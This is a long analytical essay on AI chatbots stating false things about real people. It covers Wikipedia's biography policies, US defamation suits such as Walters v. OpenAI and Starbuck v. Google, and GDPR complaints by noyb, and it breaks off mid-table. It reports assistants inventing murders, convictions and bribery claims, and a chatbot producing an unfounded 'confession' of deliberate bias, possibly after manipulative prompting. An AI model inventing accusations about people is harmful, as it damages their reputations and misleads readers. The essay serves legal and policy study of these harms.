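Wikipedia's rule on categories suits short answers from an assistant. Categories are labels such as "Criminals", which leave no room for qualification. Editors may apply that label only if the incident is relevant to the person's notability, reliable third-party sources published it, a court convicted the person, and no appeal overturned the conviction. If an appeal court clears the person, editors must remove the label, while a full article could explain both the trial and the appeal. A one-line answer resembles a label more than an article, so a damaging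 word in it should have stronger support than it would need in a longer answer with more context.

The ban on court records needs more adjustment. Read literally, its reference to "other public documents" would also exclude the council's notice that Tarrick had resigned, which is the best evidence of who holds the office. A model could follow the ban for accusations and still use official notices for posts held and dates. The ban makes sense when a model chooses what to tell a stranger about Tarrick, but much less sense when the user has supplied the document, as can't happen with an encyclopedia. If a lawyer uploads a judgment and asks for a summary, the model should write one and attribute each statement to the judgment.

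### Rules that need new machinery

Wikipedia protects most people by having no article about them. In 2024 it had over a million articles about living people, covering well under one person in a thousand. Under the policy, editors generally avoid writing a biography of a low-profile person known only for a minor event or a minor part in one. Users can ask a language model about anyone, so it can produce a confident biography of someone who would never qualify for an article. The model is likely to have the least information about such people.

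Wikipedia's editors decide openly who counts as a public figure, and later editors can read their reasons. A model has to decide within seconds and may decide differently in the next conversation. A developer could make the decisions more consistent by writing down criteria and testing the model on a fixed set of people, including hard cases such as small-town mayors, former child actors and relatives of politicians. Written criteria would not settle the disagreements among Wikipedia's editors, but they would let outsiders see which side the developer had taken.

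Errors in an assistant's answers are also much harder to notice than errors on Wikipedia. Seigenthaler's friend found the hoax because anyone could open the article. Suppose that 10,000 people ask an assistant about Tarrick in a year and it invents a bribery charge in 1% of its answers. Then 100 people would read the accusation, each in a separate conversation, and Tarrick may never meet any of them. If he asks the assistant about himself once, there is a 99% chance that the answer won't include the charge. A real model's error rate would vary with the wording of the question. The developer could find the problem by asking about him hundreds of times in different ways, but it would need a reason to choose his name.

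Complaints about a model's answers are also hard to document. Wikipedia's *Biographies of living persons/Noticeboard* tells people to link to the edit that added defamatory text rather than paste the text into a complaint. The link shows what changed and when, without spreading the accusation. Tarrick has no such link. At best he has a screenshot from someone else's conversation, which doesn't show which version of the model wrote the answer or what pages it had retrieved. A stored record of the answer, with an identifier that the user could pass on, would serve the same purpose as Wikipedia's link. Storing every conversation would create a privacy problem for users, so such records might be kept only when a user reports an answer.

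Once an editor deletes a false claim, every later reader of the article sees the corrected version, but correcting a model in one conversation usually doesn't change what it tells the next user. To match Wikipedia's rule that a deleted claim stays out until someone justifies restoring it, a developer would need a shared list of rejected claims and a program that checks answers against it. Like Wikidata's deprecated rank, the list could spread the accusations it records, so only the checking program and a few reviewers should be able to read it, and the model should not use it to write answers.

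Checking claims before publication may be easier for a model than it was for Wikipedia. Flagged Revisions depended on experienced volunteers to approve each edit, and readers had to wait for them. A second program could examine an assistant's draft for accusations and reports of deaths, open the cited sources, and remove any claims they don't support before the user sees the answer. This would add seconds and some cost, as a search does. The checker would also make mistakes, and an overcautious one could remove a minister's real conviction along with Tarrick's invented one.

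## American defamation suits over chatbot statements

Someone falsely accused by a chatbot has no article to edit, as there would be on Wikipedia. If the developer doesn't correct the output, the main remedy in the United States is a suit for defamation, the legal wrong of harming a person's reputation with a false statement. Such suits are still rare. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a June post on a blog written mostly by law professors, puts the number of claims over AI output in US courts at nine.

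### What a plaintiff has to prove

Each state has its own defamation law, but the main requirements are similar. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, the defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the plaintiff, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and the plaintiff must suffer an injury. The statement must also be a false statement of fact, so an opinion such as "he was a dull mayor" doesn't count.

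Suppose an assistant falsely tells an employer that Owen Tarrick, the former mayor of Dunmere, took bribes. The claim names him and would damage his reputation. It also counts as published, even in one private chat, because publication only requires that someone other than Tarrick receive it. If Tarrick asks the assistant about himself and nobody else sees the answer, there is no publication.

States differ on what injury a plaintiff must prove. Delaware doesn't require proof of financial loss for certain kinds of statement, which traditionally include accusations of serious crime. Tennessee never presumes harm, but it accepts evidence of humiliation, emotional distress or lost standing in the community.

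The plaintiff also has to show that the defendant was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is. Under the US Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require spite. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. In most states, private plaintiffs need to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

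A former mayor suing over a claim that he took bribes in office would almost certainly need to prove actual malice. An accountant with the same name would probably need to prove only negligence if the assistant made the same accusation against him. The mayor therefore has the weaker claim in court, and he is also the one the model has more information about.

The fault rules assume a human publisher. When the defendant is an organization, Adams explains, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. A reporter and an editor have usually read a newspaper's sentence before it appears, but nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Unless someone has already warned the company, it is hard to see how anyone there could know that a particular accusation is false.

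### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but in May 2025 it granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute to decide.

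Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokespeople. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports OpenAI's argument that Riehl already had the complaint and had seen a press release about it. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that quotes the ruling at length.

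According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT also warned Riehl that it could not access the internet or open his link to the complaint, and that it had no information about the period in which the suit began. It still wrote a summary, although the lawsuit came after the model's training cutoff and ChatGPT had no text about the case to draw on.

The court first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts", given the warnings and his experience. The court added that Riehl had not believed the answer.

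Walters had already objected to this argument in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", and argued that libel law would be very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough. AEI defends the ruling, arguing that it encourages companies to be open about their products' faults.

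The gossip comparison is more convincing against general warnings than against the ones Riehl received. A reader who sees "I cannot open this link" knows that the summary can't be based on the document. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears with true and false answers alike, so it gives no reason to doubt one more than another. The ruling's reasoning about a reader "in Riehl's position" doesn't obviously cover an employer who asks about a job applicant, sees only the general warning and has no court papers to hand.

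Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. The court replied that this standard would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently.

A better-prepared plaintiff could offer evidence of what a careful developer would do. Such a developer might stop its assistant from summarizing a document that it has just said it can't open. The developer could apply that rule without knowing anything about Walters or the foundation, and it would have prevented the error. The court accepted the view of OpenAI's expert, which Walters did not rebut, that the company's efforts against invented claims were "industry-leading". Eric Goldman's blog criticizes that comparison because a dominant company largely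 sets the standard by which the court then judges it. Smaller developers with fewer resources could find the same standard hard to meet.

Walters had said that his programme reached 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment, and the court treated him as a public figure, at least on the subject of the alleged embezzlement. He therefore needed to prove actual malice. His evidence was that OpenAI knew its product made mistakes, but that did not show it knew this particular statement was false. Nobody had told OpenAI about the embezzlement claim before Riehl read it.

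Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. ABA Journal reports that he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. Such a request would also have given OpenAI notice of the false claim.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes meaning, fault and damages as independent reasons for the result. OpenAI would therefore have won even if the court had given the company's warnings no weight. The ruling came from a Georgia trial court, so it doesn't bind courts in other states.

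### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he attributes to its AI products. Some describe criminal convictions that he says never happened and accusations from an ex-wife who doesn't exist. He also alleges that the products made up sources. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, before either side has had to produce evidence, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks whether it is "reasonably conceivable" that the plaintiff could win. The claim only has to be possible, which is less than federal courts require. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong. Google also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not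 have to decide whether it can.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. Starbuck described two people without naming them. One asked him about assault allegations she had seen in a Google AI answer, and the other had come to believe that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The judge found this sufficient for now but noted that proof could be harder later. Delaware law requires proof that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believed it. Riehl's disbelief, which helped OpenAI in Georgia, would therefore matter less in Delaware.

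Google also relied on its disclaimers. The judge did not know what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them, so she put off deciding the issue until there was evidence. In Walters, by contrast, the court had a record of the warnings that one reader saw.

The largest difference from Walters is the notice Google received. Starbuck says he first complained publicly in December 2023, when Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Starbuck says the employee wrote to him in February 2024 that attempts to help had failed. Google's legal department then received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the suit came after the second letter, starting two days later.

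The judge had not seen the letters, and their contents matter. The alleged statements place Starbuck at the Capitol riot four times between 15 and 27 August. If the letters denied that claim, Google had a specific warning and repeated the claim anyway. But on 17 October a Google product allegedly generated a statement that he had shot a man in the leg. That accusation appears only once on the list, and a letter from August could hardly have denied it unless it had come up before.

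This distinction would rarely matter for a newspaper, because a correction deals with a known sentence, but a model can produce a new accusation about the same person every day. Starbuck's best argument about the newer accusations is that Google knew its products kept inventing crimes about him, which is more specific than knowing that they sometimes make mistakes. The ruling leaves open the hard question of whether that knowledge amounts to recklessness about a sentence nobody has yet seen.

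How long Google had to fix the problem also matters. Seventeen of the 22 statements date from the 15 days after the second letter. A company might reasonably need some of that time to investigate, but the later statements are harder to excuse. If the earlier complaints to Google count, the period is considerably longer. The judge was willing to consider them, even though they concerned Bard, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini.

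### A chatbot's statements about itself

Part of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot. He alleges that it generated text admitting that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If the claim about bias were true, it would be direct evidence of actual malice.

Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the supposed admission. Adams replied that she could not assume the system's output was always false, because that would draw an inference in Google's favour. She called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the AI could understand its own programming and had described it accurately.

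This is a defensible reading of Delaware's rules for an early motion, but the chatbot's statements are very weak evidence about Google. A model describes its own design the same way it writes a biography, by choosing likely words, and some models misstate even their own training cutoffs. When a user has just complained of repeated lies about himself, a confession from the chatbot also becomes a likely continuation of the conversation. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Gemini reply from the lawsuit that begins "It appears I have a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information".

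The user count is also doubtful because a model's weights hold no running total of its conversations with other people. To calculate 2,843,917, the chatbot would need access to Google's logs and a way to decide which answers in them were false, and the number's precision doesn't make it any more likely that the chatbot had either.

Google's logs could show how many users received a particular statement, and its training data, internal messages and standing instructions to the model could show whether anyone set out to harm Starbuck. If those records contain no evidence of such intent, the "admission" is another invented claim, about Google rather than Starbuck. The transcripts are still evidence of what the product wrote and when, but they do not establish whether its statements about itself were accurate.

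A developer can reduce this confusion by training its assistant not to describe its makers' motives or its past conversations unless it has records of them. When someone complains of a false accusation, the assistant can acknowledge that the answer was unsupported and explain how to report it, but it has no basis for saying that the company planned the accusation.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's suit concerns Google's AI Overviews, which reach people who may never have chosen to consult a chatbot. His central allegation is that an Overview presented him as serving a life sentence for multiple murders, according to the legal news report *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025).

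According to Bot Mutiny, the first such answers appeared in late May 2025. One cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says in his complaint that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and that the company privately apologized for an unknown error by its AI. The 2026 answer that placed him in prison therefore came more than a year after he first complained to Google.

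The system could plausibly have confused him with another man in his story, because *Black Bird* is about a prisoner who befriends a suspected serial killer for the FBI, and a page about the series would normally mention both men. The 2026 answer also gave Butner, North Carolina, as the place of imprisonment. The system might have taken that detail from a sentence about someone else, although models also invent precise details. The retrieved documents would settle whether there was a mix-up and show whether Google needed to correct a source, the search or the step that turns documents into an answer.

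In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed part of Keene's suit against Google to continue. Keene is a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), Google had argued that the disclaimers accompanying AI Overviews would keep ordinary users from taking them as factual. The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, a question he could not resolve on a motion to dismiss.

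Keene amended his complaint on 14 October to add chatbot answers from July and September 2026. He says these answers called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and reported that he had been sentenced for a weapons conspiracy. He denies ever having sold guns, faced a weapons charge or been a kingpin. None of the allegations in his complaint has been proven.

If they are accurate, the new answers did not simply repeat the one he first reported. A filter that blocked the words "life sentence" would have missed all three. The repeated claim of a life sentence is probably his best evidence on notice, since Google could hardly deny having been warned about it.

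| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | Keene v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the ruling | Summary judgment, with evidence | Motion to dismiss, before evidence | Motion to dismiss, before evidence |
| Known readers | One, who disbelieved the answer | Two unnamed people, according to Starbuck | Several named people, according to Keene |
| Warnings to readers | Shown in evidence, some of them specific | Contents not yet in evidence | In dispute |
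| Complaint before the answer | None | Several alleged | Alleged for the later answers |
| Result | OpenAI won | The whole case continues | Part of the case continues |

*When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, 2026), a June 2026 survey by two lawyers, concluded that early suits were struggling, especially where there were disclaimers or no proof of harm. The two later Google rulings, however, show that a plaintiff who alleges earlier complaints can get far enough to demand evidence. No plaintiff in these three cases has yet proved actual malice.

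### True documents, false summaries

The plaintiff in Battle v. Microsoft complained of an identity mix-up. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the case concerns AI output that merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names.

The legal requirement that a statement refer to the plaintiff applies differently when a chatbot confuses two people with the same name than when it invents a claim. "Owen Tarrick went to prison for fraud in 2021" is true of the accountant, but it becomes a false statement about the mayor if the user asked about the mayor or the answer adds "who led Dunmere until 2026". A court would need the question as well as the answer to decide which man a reader would think the statement was about.

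Confusing two people who share a name is also a promising basis for a negligence claim. A developer can't easily predict that its model will invent a bribery charge, but it knows that people share names. Comparing age, job and location before attributing two documents to the same person is a simple precaution, and a private plaintiff could argue that a careful company would take it. The same evidence wouldn't by itself prove actual malice.

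In 2026, a crypto entrepreneur sued Google and X, alleging that Google's AI and Grok had both reported that a federal court held him responsible for deception or fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. The court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations undecided because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

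The Volokh Conspiracy compares this to ordinary libel claims against newspapers that overstate an allegation. In its reading, Grok seems to have been right to attribute the fraud claim to the SEC but wrong to attribute it to a court, so the court finding was invented even though the source was accurate. A program that only checks whether the cited page contains the man's name and the word "fraud" would miss this error. The check has to cover who made the accusation and what the court decided, the same distinction that Wikipedia's editors draw between "charged with murder" and "murderer".

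Harm is easier to show when money is at stake. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes Wolf River Electric's suit against Google, in which the solar company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after an AI tool falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company.

### When a true accusation expires

Most stale answers aren't defamatory, because the old status isn't shameful. Calling Tarrick the mayor after he has resigned is false, but it doesn't harm his reputation. An outdated job title can still do harm when readers connect it with something that happened later, as it did for the former Converse marketing chief.

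A statement about a criminal case can become false as the case proceeds. Suppose that a grand jury indicts a charity's treasurer in May 2025 and a trial jury acquits her of every charge in February 2026. "She is under indictment" is true from May until the verdict and false afterwards, while "She was indicted in May 2025" remains true. A present-tense answer describes the day the user reads it, so a model that answers "She is under indictment" in December 2026 has made a false and damaging statement, even if every document in its training data was accurate.

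A newspaper's 2025 article is easier to defend because it has a date, and readers understand that it describes the situation at that time. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that accurate news reports of an arrest did not become false when Connecticut later erased the arrest from its official records. A chatbot writes a new sentence for every user, by default without a date, so it is doubtful that a developer could use the same reasoning to defend a statement that someone "is under indictment".

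Even so, the treasurer would have to prove fault. If she is a private person, she could argue that a careful developer would search before stating that anyone faces criminal charges, because such charges always end. That argument gets stronger as the training cutoff gets older. If she is a public figure, she would need evidence that someone at the company knew of the acquittal or recklessly ignored it. A letter with a copy of the verdict would provide much of that evidence.

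A statement with an as-of date can be accurate and still mislead. If a woman was indicted and later acquitted, a reader told that "as of June 2025 she was under indictment" will probably assume that the case is still open or ended badly for her. Some American courts allow defamation claims over what a literally true statement implies. An assistant that can search should give the acquittal along with the charge. One that can't search should usually leave the charge out or, if the user specifically asks about it, at least say that it doesn't know how the case ended.

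| Answer | False when given? | Harmful to reputation? | Main difficulty for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He is the mayor", after he resigned | Yes | Usually not | No defamatory meaning |
| "She is under indictment", after an acquittal | Yes | Yes | Proving that the company knew or should have checked |
| "Police charged him with bribery", invented | Yes | Yes | Proving fault if nobody had complained before |
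| "He went to prison", true of a namesake | Yes, if it refers to him | Yes | Showing whom readers understood it to mean, and fault |
| "He died in May", while he is alive | Yes | Usually not | Dying is not discreditable |

### Defamation and death

American law generally doesn't let a dead person's estate or relatives sue over a false statement made about that person after their death, because it treats reputation as a personal interest that ends with the person's life. Relatives can sue if the statement also defames them. For example, "He ran the fraud with his daughter" accuses a living daughter as well as her dead father.

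This rule lets historians write about the dead without defending each sentence against lawsuits from descendants. It also leaves families without a remedy when a model falsely accuses someone who died last week of a crime. Wikipedia's policy can still cover such a claim, but a developer concerned only with legal liability would have little reason to be as careful.

The law considers whether the person is actually dead, not whether the model has described them as dead. If an assistant wrongly decides that Tarrick has died and then repeats a rumour about him, he can still sue. This is a practical reason for a model to presume that someone is living when it decides how much support an accusation needs.

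A false report of a death is usually not defamatory on its own, because it doesn't suggest that the person did anything wrong. It can still frighten relatives and cause the person serious trouble with banks and employers. New Jersey's highest court reached this conclusion in *Decker v. Princeton Packet* (1989), a case about a newspaper that published a false obituary. A false report can be defamatory if it includes damaging details about how the person died. Adding "while fleeing the police" to "Tarrick died in May", for example, accuses him of a crime.

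Defamation law therefore offers almost no protection when a chatbot wrongly reports that someone is dead, one of the most basic errors a model can make about a person. If the error keeps recurring, that person may have to rely on the developer's own correction process, or on laws about the accuracy of personal data in places that have them.

### Should a complaint create a duty?

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about AI and libel, thinks a company that has been notified of a false statement could be liable even when the plaintiff is a public figure. He argues in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that Starbuck might show actual malice if he can prove that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements and the company continued to publish them. The relevant knowledge is the company's rather than the AI's, so it doesn't matter whether a model can know anything. This also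 answers the objection from Walters that a developer can't prevent every mistake, because after a complaint the developer only has to deal with a mistake it knows about.

American law has traditionally not expected bookshops and newsagents to read everything they sell, but they can become liable once they know, or have reason to know, that a particular item is defamatory. This is an older model for a developer's duty to act after notice. Such a duty is easier to justify for a developer, which has far more control over its output than a bookshop has over a book. It is also harder to fulfil, because the developer has to stop a claim that may return in different words, not just remove one title from sale.

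A duty that begins only after notice does nothing for the first person harmed, and Tarrick can't complain about an answer he has never seen. Such a duty could also let people suppress true facts. If every complaint created a risk of liability, the easiest response would be to remove whatever the complainant disliked. Wikipedia's editors already face this pressure.

When someone complains, the developer should therefore check the claim rather than remove it automatically. It needs the false statement, the question that produced it, the date and product, and some evidence that the statement is wrong. Starbuck's case shows why these details matter, since the judge could not tell which claims his letters had denied. The developer can then test the question in several wordings, look for a reliable source and suppress the claim if it finds none. Keeping a dated record of the complaint and the response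 would also help an honest developer show that it hadn't acted recklessly.

Google has offered a different defence to Starbuck's accusations. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who is "creative enough" can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading, ABA Journal reports. This is true, and it should affect who is blamed. A user who instructs an assistant to write a fake criminal record for Tarrick knows that the result is fiction, and if the user then spreads it, most of the blame is theirs. But a user who asks "Who is Owen Tarrick?" has not asked for fiction. A full transcript, including earlier turns, would usually show a court whether the user prompted the false claim. Asking the same neutral question in fresh conversations would show whether the claim appears without encouragement.

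According to Eric Goldman's blog, if the warnings in Walters are enough to defeat liability generally, courts have little left to decide in such suits. That would be strange for products meant to answer factual questions. Companies encourage people to rely on the answers, and an Overview at the top of a search page looks like a finding. A warning deserves more weight when it identifies what the system couldn't check, as ChatGPT's did for Riehl, than when it is unchanging small print.

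### The open question of Section 230

Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a resident of Dunmere posts a false accusation about Tarrick on a social network, Tarrick can generally sue the resident but not the network. The protection doesn't cover information that the service itself created, even in part.

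Section 230 doesn't seem to protect a company from a suit over a bribery accusation that its model made up, because no other person provided it. In Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the Starbuck case, Volokh says Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a ruling in another case, Bouck, that let claims against a platform proceed on the theory that its generative tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The court ruled before hearing any evidence, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts and may not survive an appeal. The decision to let Starbuck's case continue doesn't help answer whether Section 230 applies, because Google's motion relied on other arguments.

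Retrieval makes it harder to determine who provided the information. If an assistant quotes a sentence from a local blog and links to it, one can reasonably argue that the blogger provided the information. If the assistant rewrites the sentence and changes "residents allege" to "police found", the assistant has added the false part. An identity mix-up falls between these cases because every fact may come from someone else's page, while the claim that they all concern one man comes from the model. To apply Section 230 to Tarrick's invented biography, a court would need to decide whether combining two accurate documents in this way counts as creating false content.

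## European data-accuracy complaints and the German ruling on AI Overviews

Besides suing for defamation, someone in Europe who finds a false statement about themselves in a chatbot's answer can complain to a public regulator that the company is handling inaccurate data about them. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), usually called the GDPR, gives them the right to complain. It also applies in Norway.

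### What the accuracy principle requires

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires this data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and whoever is responsible for it must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, so people can demand that a company correct inaccurate data about them. According to *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, the company must correct errors on its own initiative, without waiting for a demand.

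A complainant doesn't have to show a damaged reputation, a reader other than themselves, or anything like the actual malice that American public figures must prove. Suppose that Dunmere is in the EU, and that Owen Tarrick, its former mayor, asks an assistant about himself and gets a wrong date of birth. He has no defamation claim, but he may have a good complaint under the GDPR. The two kinds of law probably treat common errors as follows:

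| Error | American defamation law | GDPR accuracy principle |
|---|---|---|
| "Tarrick is the mayor", after he resigned | Usually no claim | Inaccurate, if the answer is about the present |
| A wrong date of birth | Usually no claim | Inaccurate |
| "Tarrick died in May", while he is alive | Usually no claim | Inaccurate |
| An invented bribery charge | A claim, if he can prove fault | Inaccurate |
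| A dead man described as living | No claim | Doesn't apply to the dead |
| A company falsely accused of fraud | A claim, if it can prove fault | Doesn't apply to companies |

The GDPR requires status claims to be kept up to date only "where necessary", and it judges accuracy by the purpose for which someone uses the data. Tarrick's term in a list of Dunmere's past mayors never needs an update. But an assistant that answers "who is the mayor?" is informing someone about the present, so an old name defeats the purpose. An as-of date should help the developer, because the old name is accurate for that date. It is unsettled how often a developer has to retrain a model, or make it search, to satisfy this rule.

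The GDPR does not apply to dead people's data, according to recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Does the GDPR apply to deceased persons?* that it can't pursue a complaint about such data. The GDPR therefore gave Francis no protection when assistants named him as the current pope a month after his death. Olaf Scholz, who was alive when ChatGPT called him chancellor, could at least have asked for a correction.

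The accuracy principle does not help someone hide accurate information, such as a minister's corruption conviction. Other GDPR rights, including the right to object, can apply to accurate data. Regulators then have to balance data protection against freedom of expression.

### A wrong date of birth

On 29 April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him instead of telling users that it didn't have the information.

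Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and to disclose what data it held about him and where it came from. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would block everything else about him too. In noyb's view, OpenAI also failed to respond properly to the request for his data. The group asked the Austrian authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply, and impose a fine.

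OpenAI's answer left Schrems a choice between a wrong birthday and no information at all. That looks more like a limit of OpenAI's filter than of the technology. A program could check each draft answer for Schrems's date of birth and delete only that. It would miss some phrasings, such as "he turned 40 last week", but it would keep the information about his career.

Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a system that can't produce accurate results can't be used to generate data about individuals. Taken literally, this standard would stop assistants from answering questions about anyone, since none of them is always right. The GDPR is less strict, requiring "every reasonable step". It would be reasonable to expect a developer to make its model admit that it doesn't know a birthday, but much less so to expect the model never to make a mistake.

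The complaint has moved slowly. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that the Austrian authority tried to settle it in May 2024. OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply in June, which noyb still considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case wasn't Austria's alone to handle. It had already said it would send the complaint to Ireland if settlement failed, because OpenAI has its main European establishment there. A complaint-handling unit at the Irish commission received the case in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed it as pending in about October 2026, nearly two and a half years after the case began.

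### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) states that no such crime took place. But Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real age gap between his sons.

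The true details make the story more believable to people who know him. They could also mean that the model had learned something about his family. But Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and a model that makes up a Norwegian family will sometimes get the town and the number of children right by chance.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the use of his data, and suggested a fine. Fines for confirmed breaches can reach 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

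By then ChatGPT no longer produced the story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports noyb's explanation that ChatGPT had gained access to web search. A real murder of this kind would have been national news, and a search would presumably find no trace of one. This protects Holmen as long as the search runs, but it doesn't show that anyone corrected the model. The original conversation also remained available at its link when noyb complained. OpenAI could have deleted this stored text about a named man, whatever the model's weights contain.

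OpenAI warns in its terms that its output may be inaccurate, and noyb treats this as an admission that the company can't meet the accuracy principle. In a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one of the group's lawyers said that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. European regulators' joint task force on ChatGPT had already taken a similar position in May 2024, when it gave its preliminary view that warnings about reliability are useful but don't satisfy the accuracy principle. In the Walters case in Georgia, by contrast, warnings helped OpenAI win.

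The Holmen complaint also went to Ireland. noyb had argued against this, saying that OpenAI's Dublin office was mostly sales staff with no real power over the model. noyb's case log lists the Irish commission as lead authority from June 2025, and the commission was still handling the complaint in October 2026.

### Whether a model stores the fact

Both complaints raise the question of what a company would have to correct. If a model's weights contain personal data, a person might be able to demand a change to the model itself. If they don't, the person can only demand a change to what the product displays.

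In a discussion paper published in July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that language models don't store personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, so that "Tarrick" might become "Tar" and "rick", and its weights record how tokens relate to one another. The authority argued that neither the fragments nor the weights have the link to a particular individual that makes information personal data. On this view, people can't demand a correction inside the model, but they can demand that the company correct the inputs and outputs of a product built on it, such as a chatbot.

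The point about fragments is weak on its own, because a compressed file doesn't contain readable names either, yet anyone can unpack it. Nobody can recover most of a model's training text from it, but if the model gives a president's correct date of birth every time someone asks, it is hard to see why that date shouldn't count as stored. The Hamburg view is more convincing for people the model has barely learned about. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai three different birthdays, there was no single wrong date in the weights to correct.

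In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted an opinion at the Irish commission's request. The board said regulators have to assess model by model whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that someone could identify people from it or extract their data by asking it questions. A developer therefore can't assume that its model is outside the GDPR just because the weights are numbers. The board listed output filters and further training meant to remove or suppress personal data among the measures that can reduce risks to people.

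The board's test is whether data from the training text can come back out. It fits a memorized birthday well but Holmen's case poorly, since no training text could have reported his conviction. His complaint doesn't depend on the test, though, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes disclosing data by transmission, and ChatGPT transmitted a statement about a named man whether or not its weights contained one. Even on Hamburg's view, he could ask OpenAI to correct the output.

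Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis for privacy professionals, suggests that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. If a user asks for a crime story with Tarrick as the villain, nobody should read the result as information about him. "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is a request for facts, and ChatGPT answered it as one. It would also be odd to exclude false statements from the definition of personal data, because the accuracy principle would then have little left to apply to.

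The legal dispute matters mainly because the available corrections do different things:

| Correction | Effect on a wrong birthday | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | The model gives the right date or says it doesn't know | The old date returns when the question is worded differently, or related facts change too |
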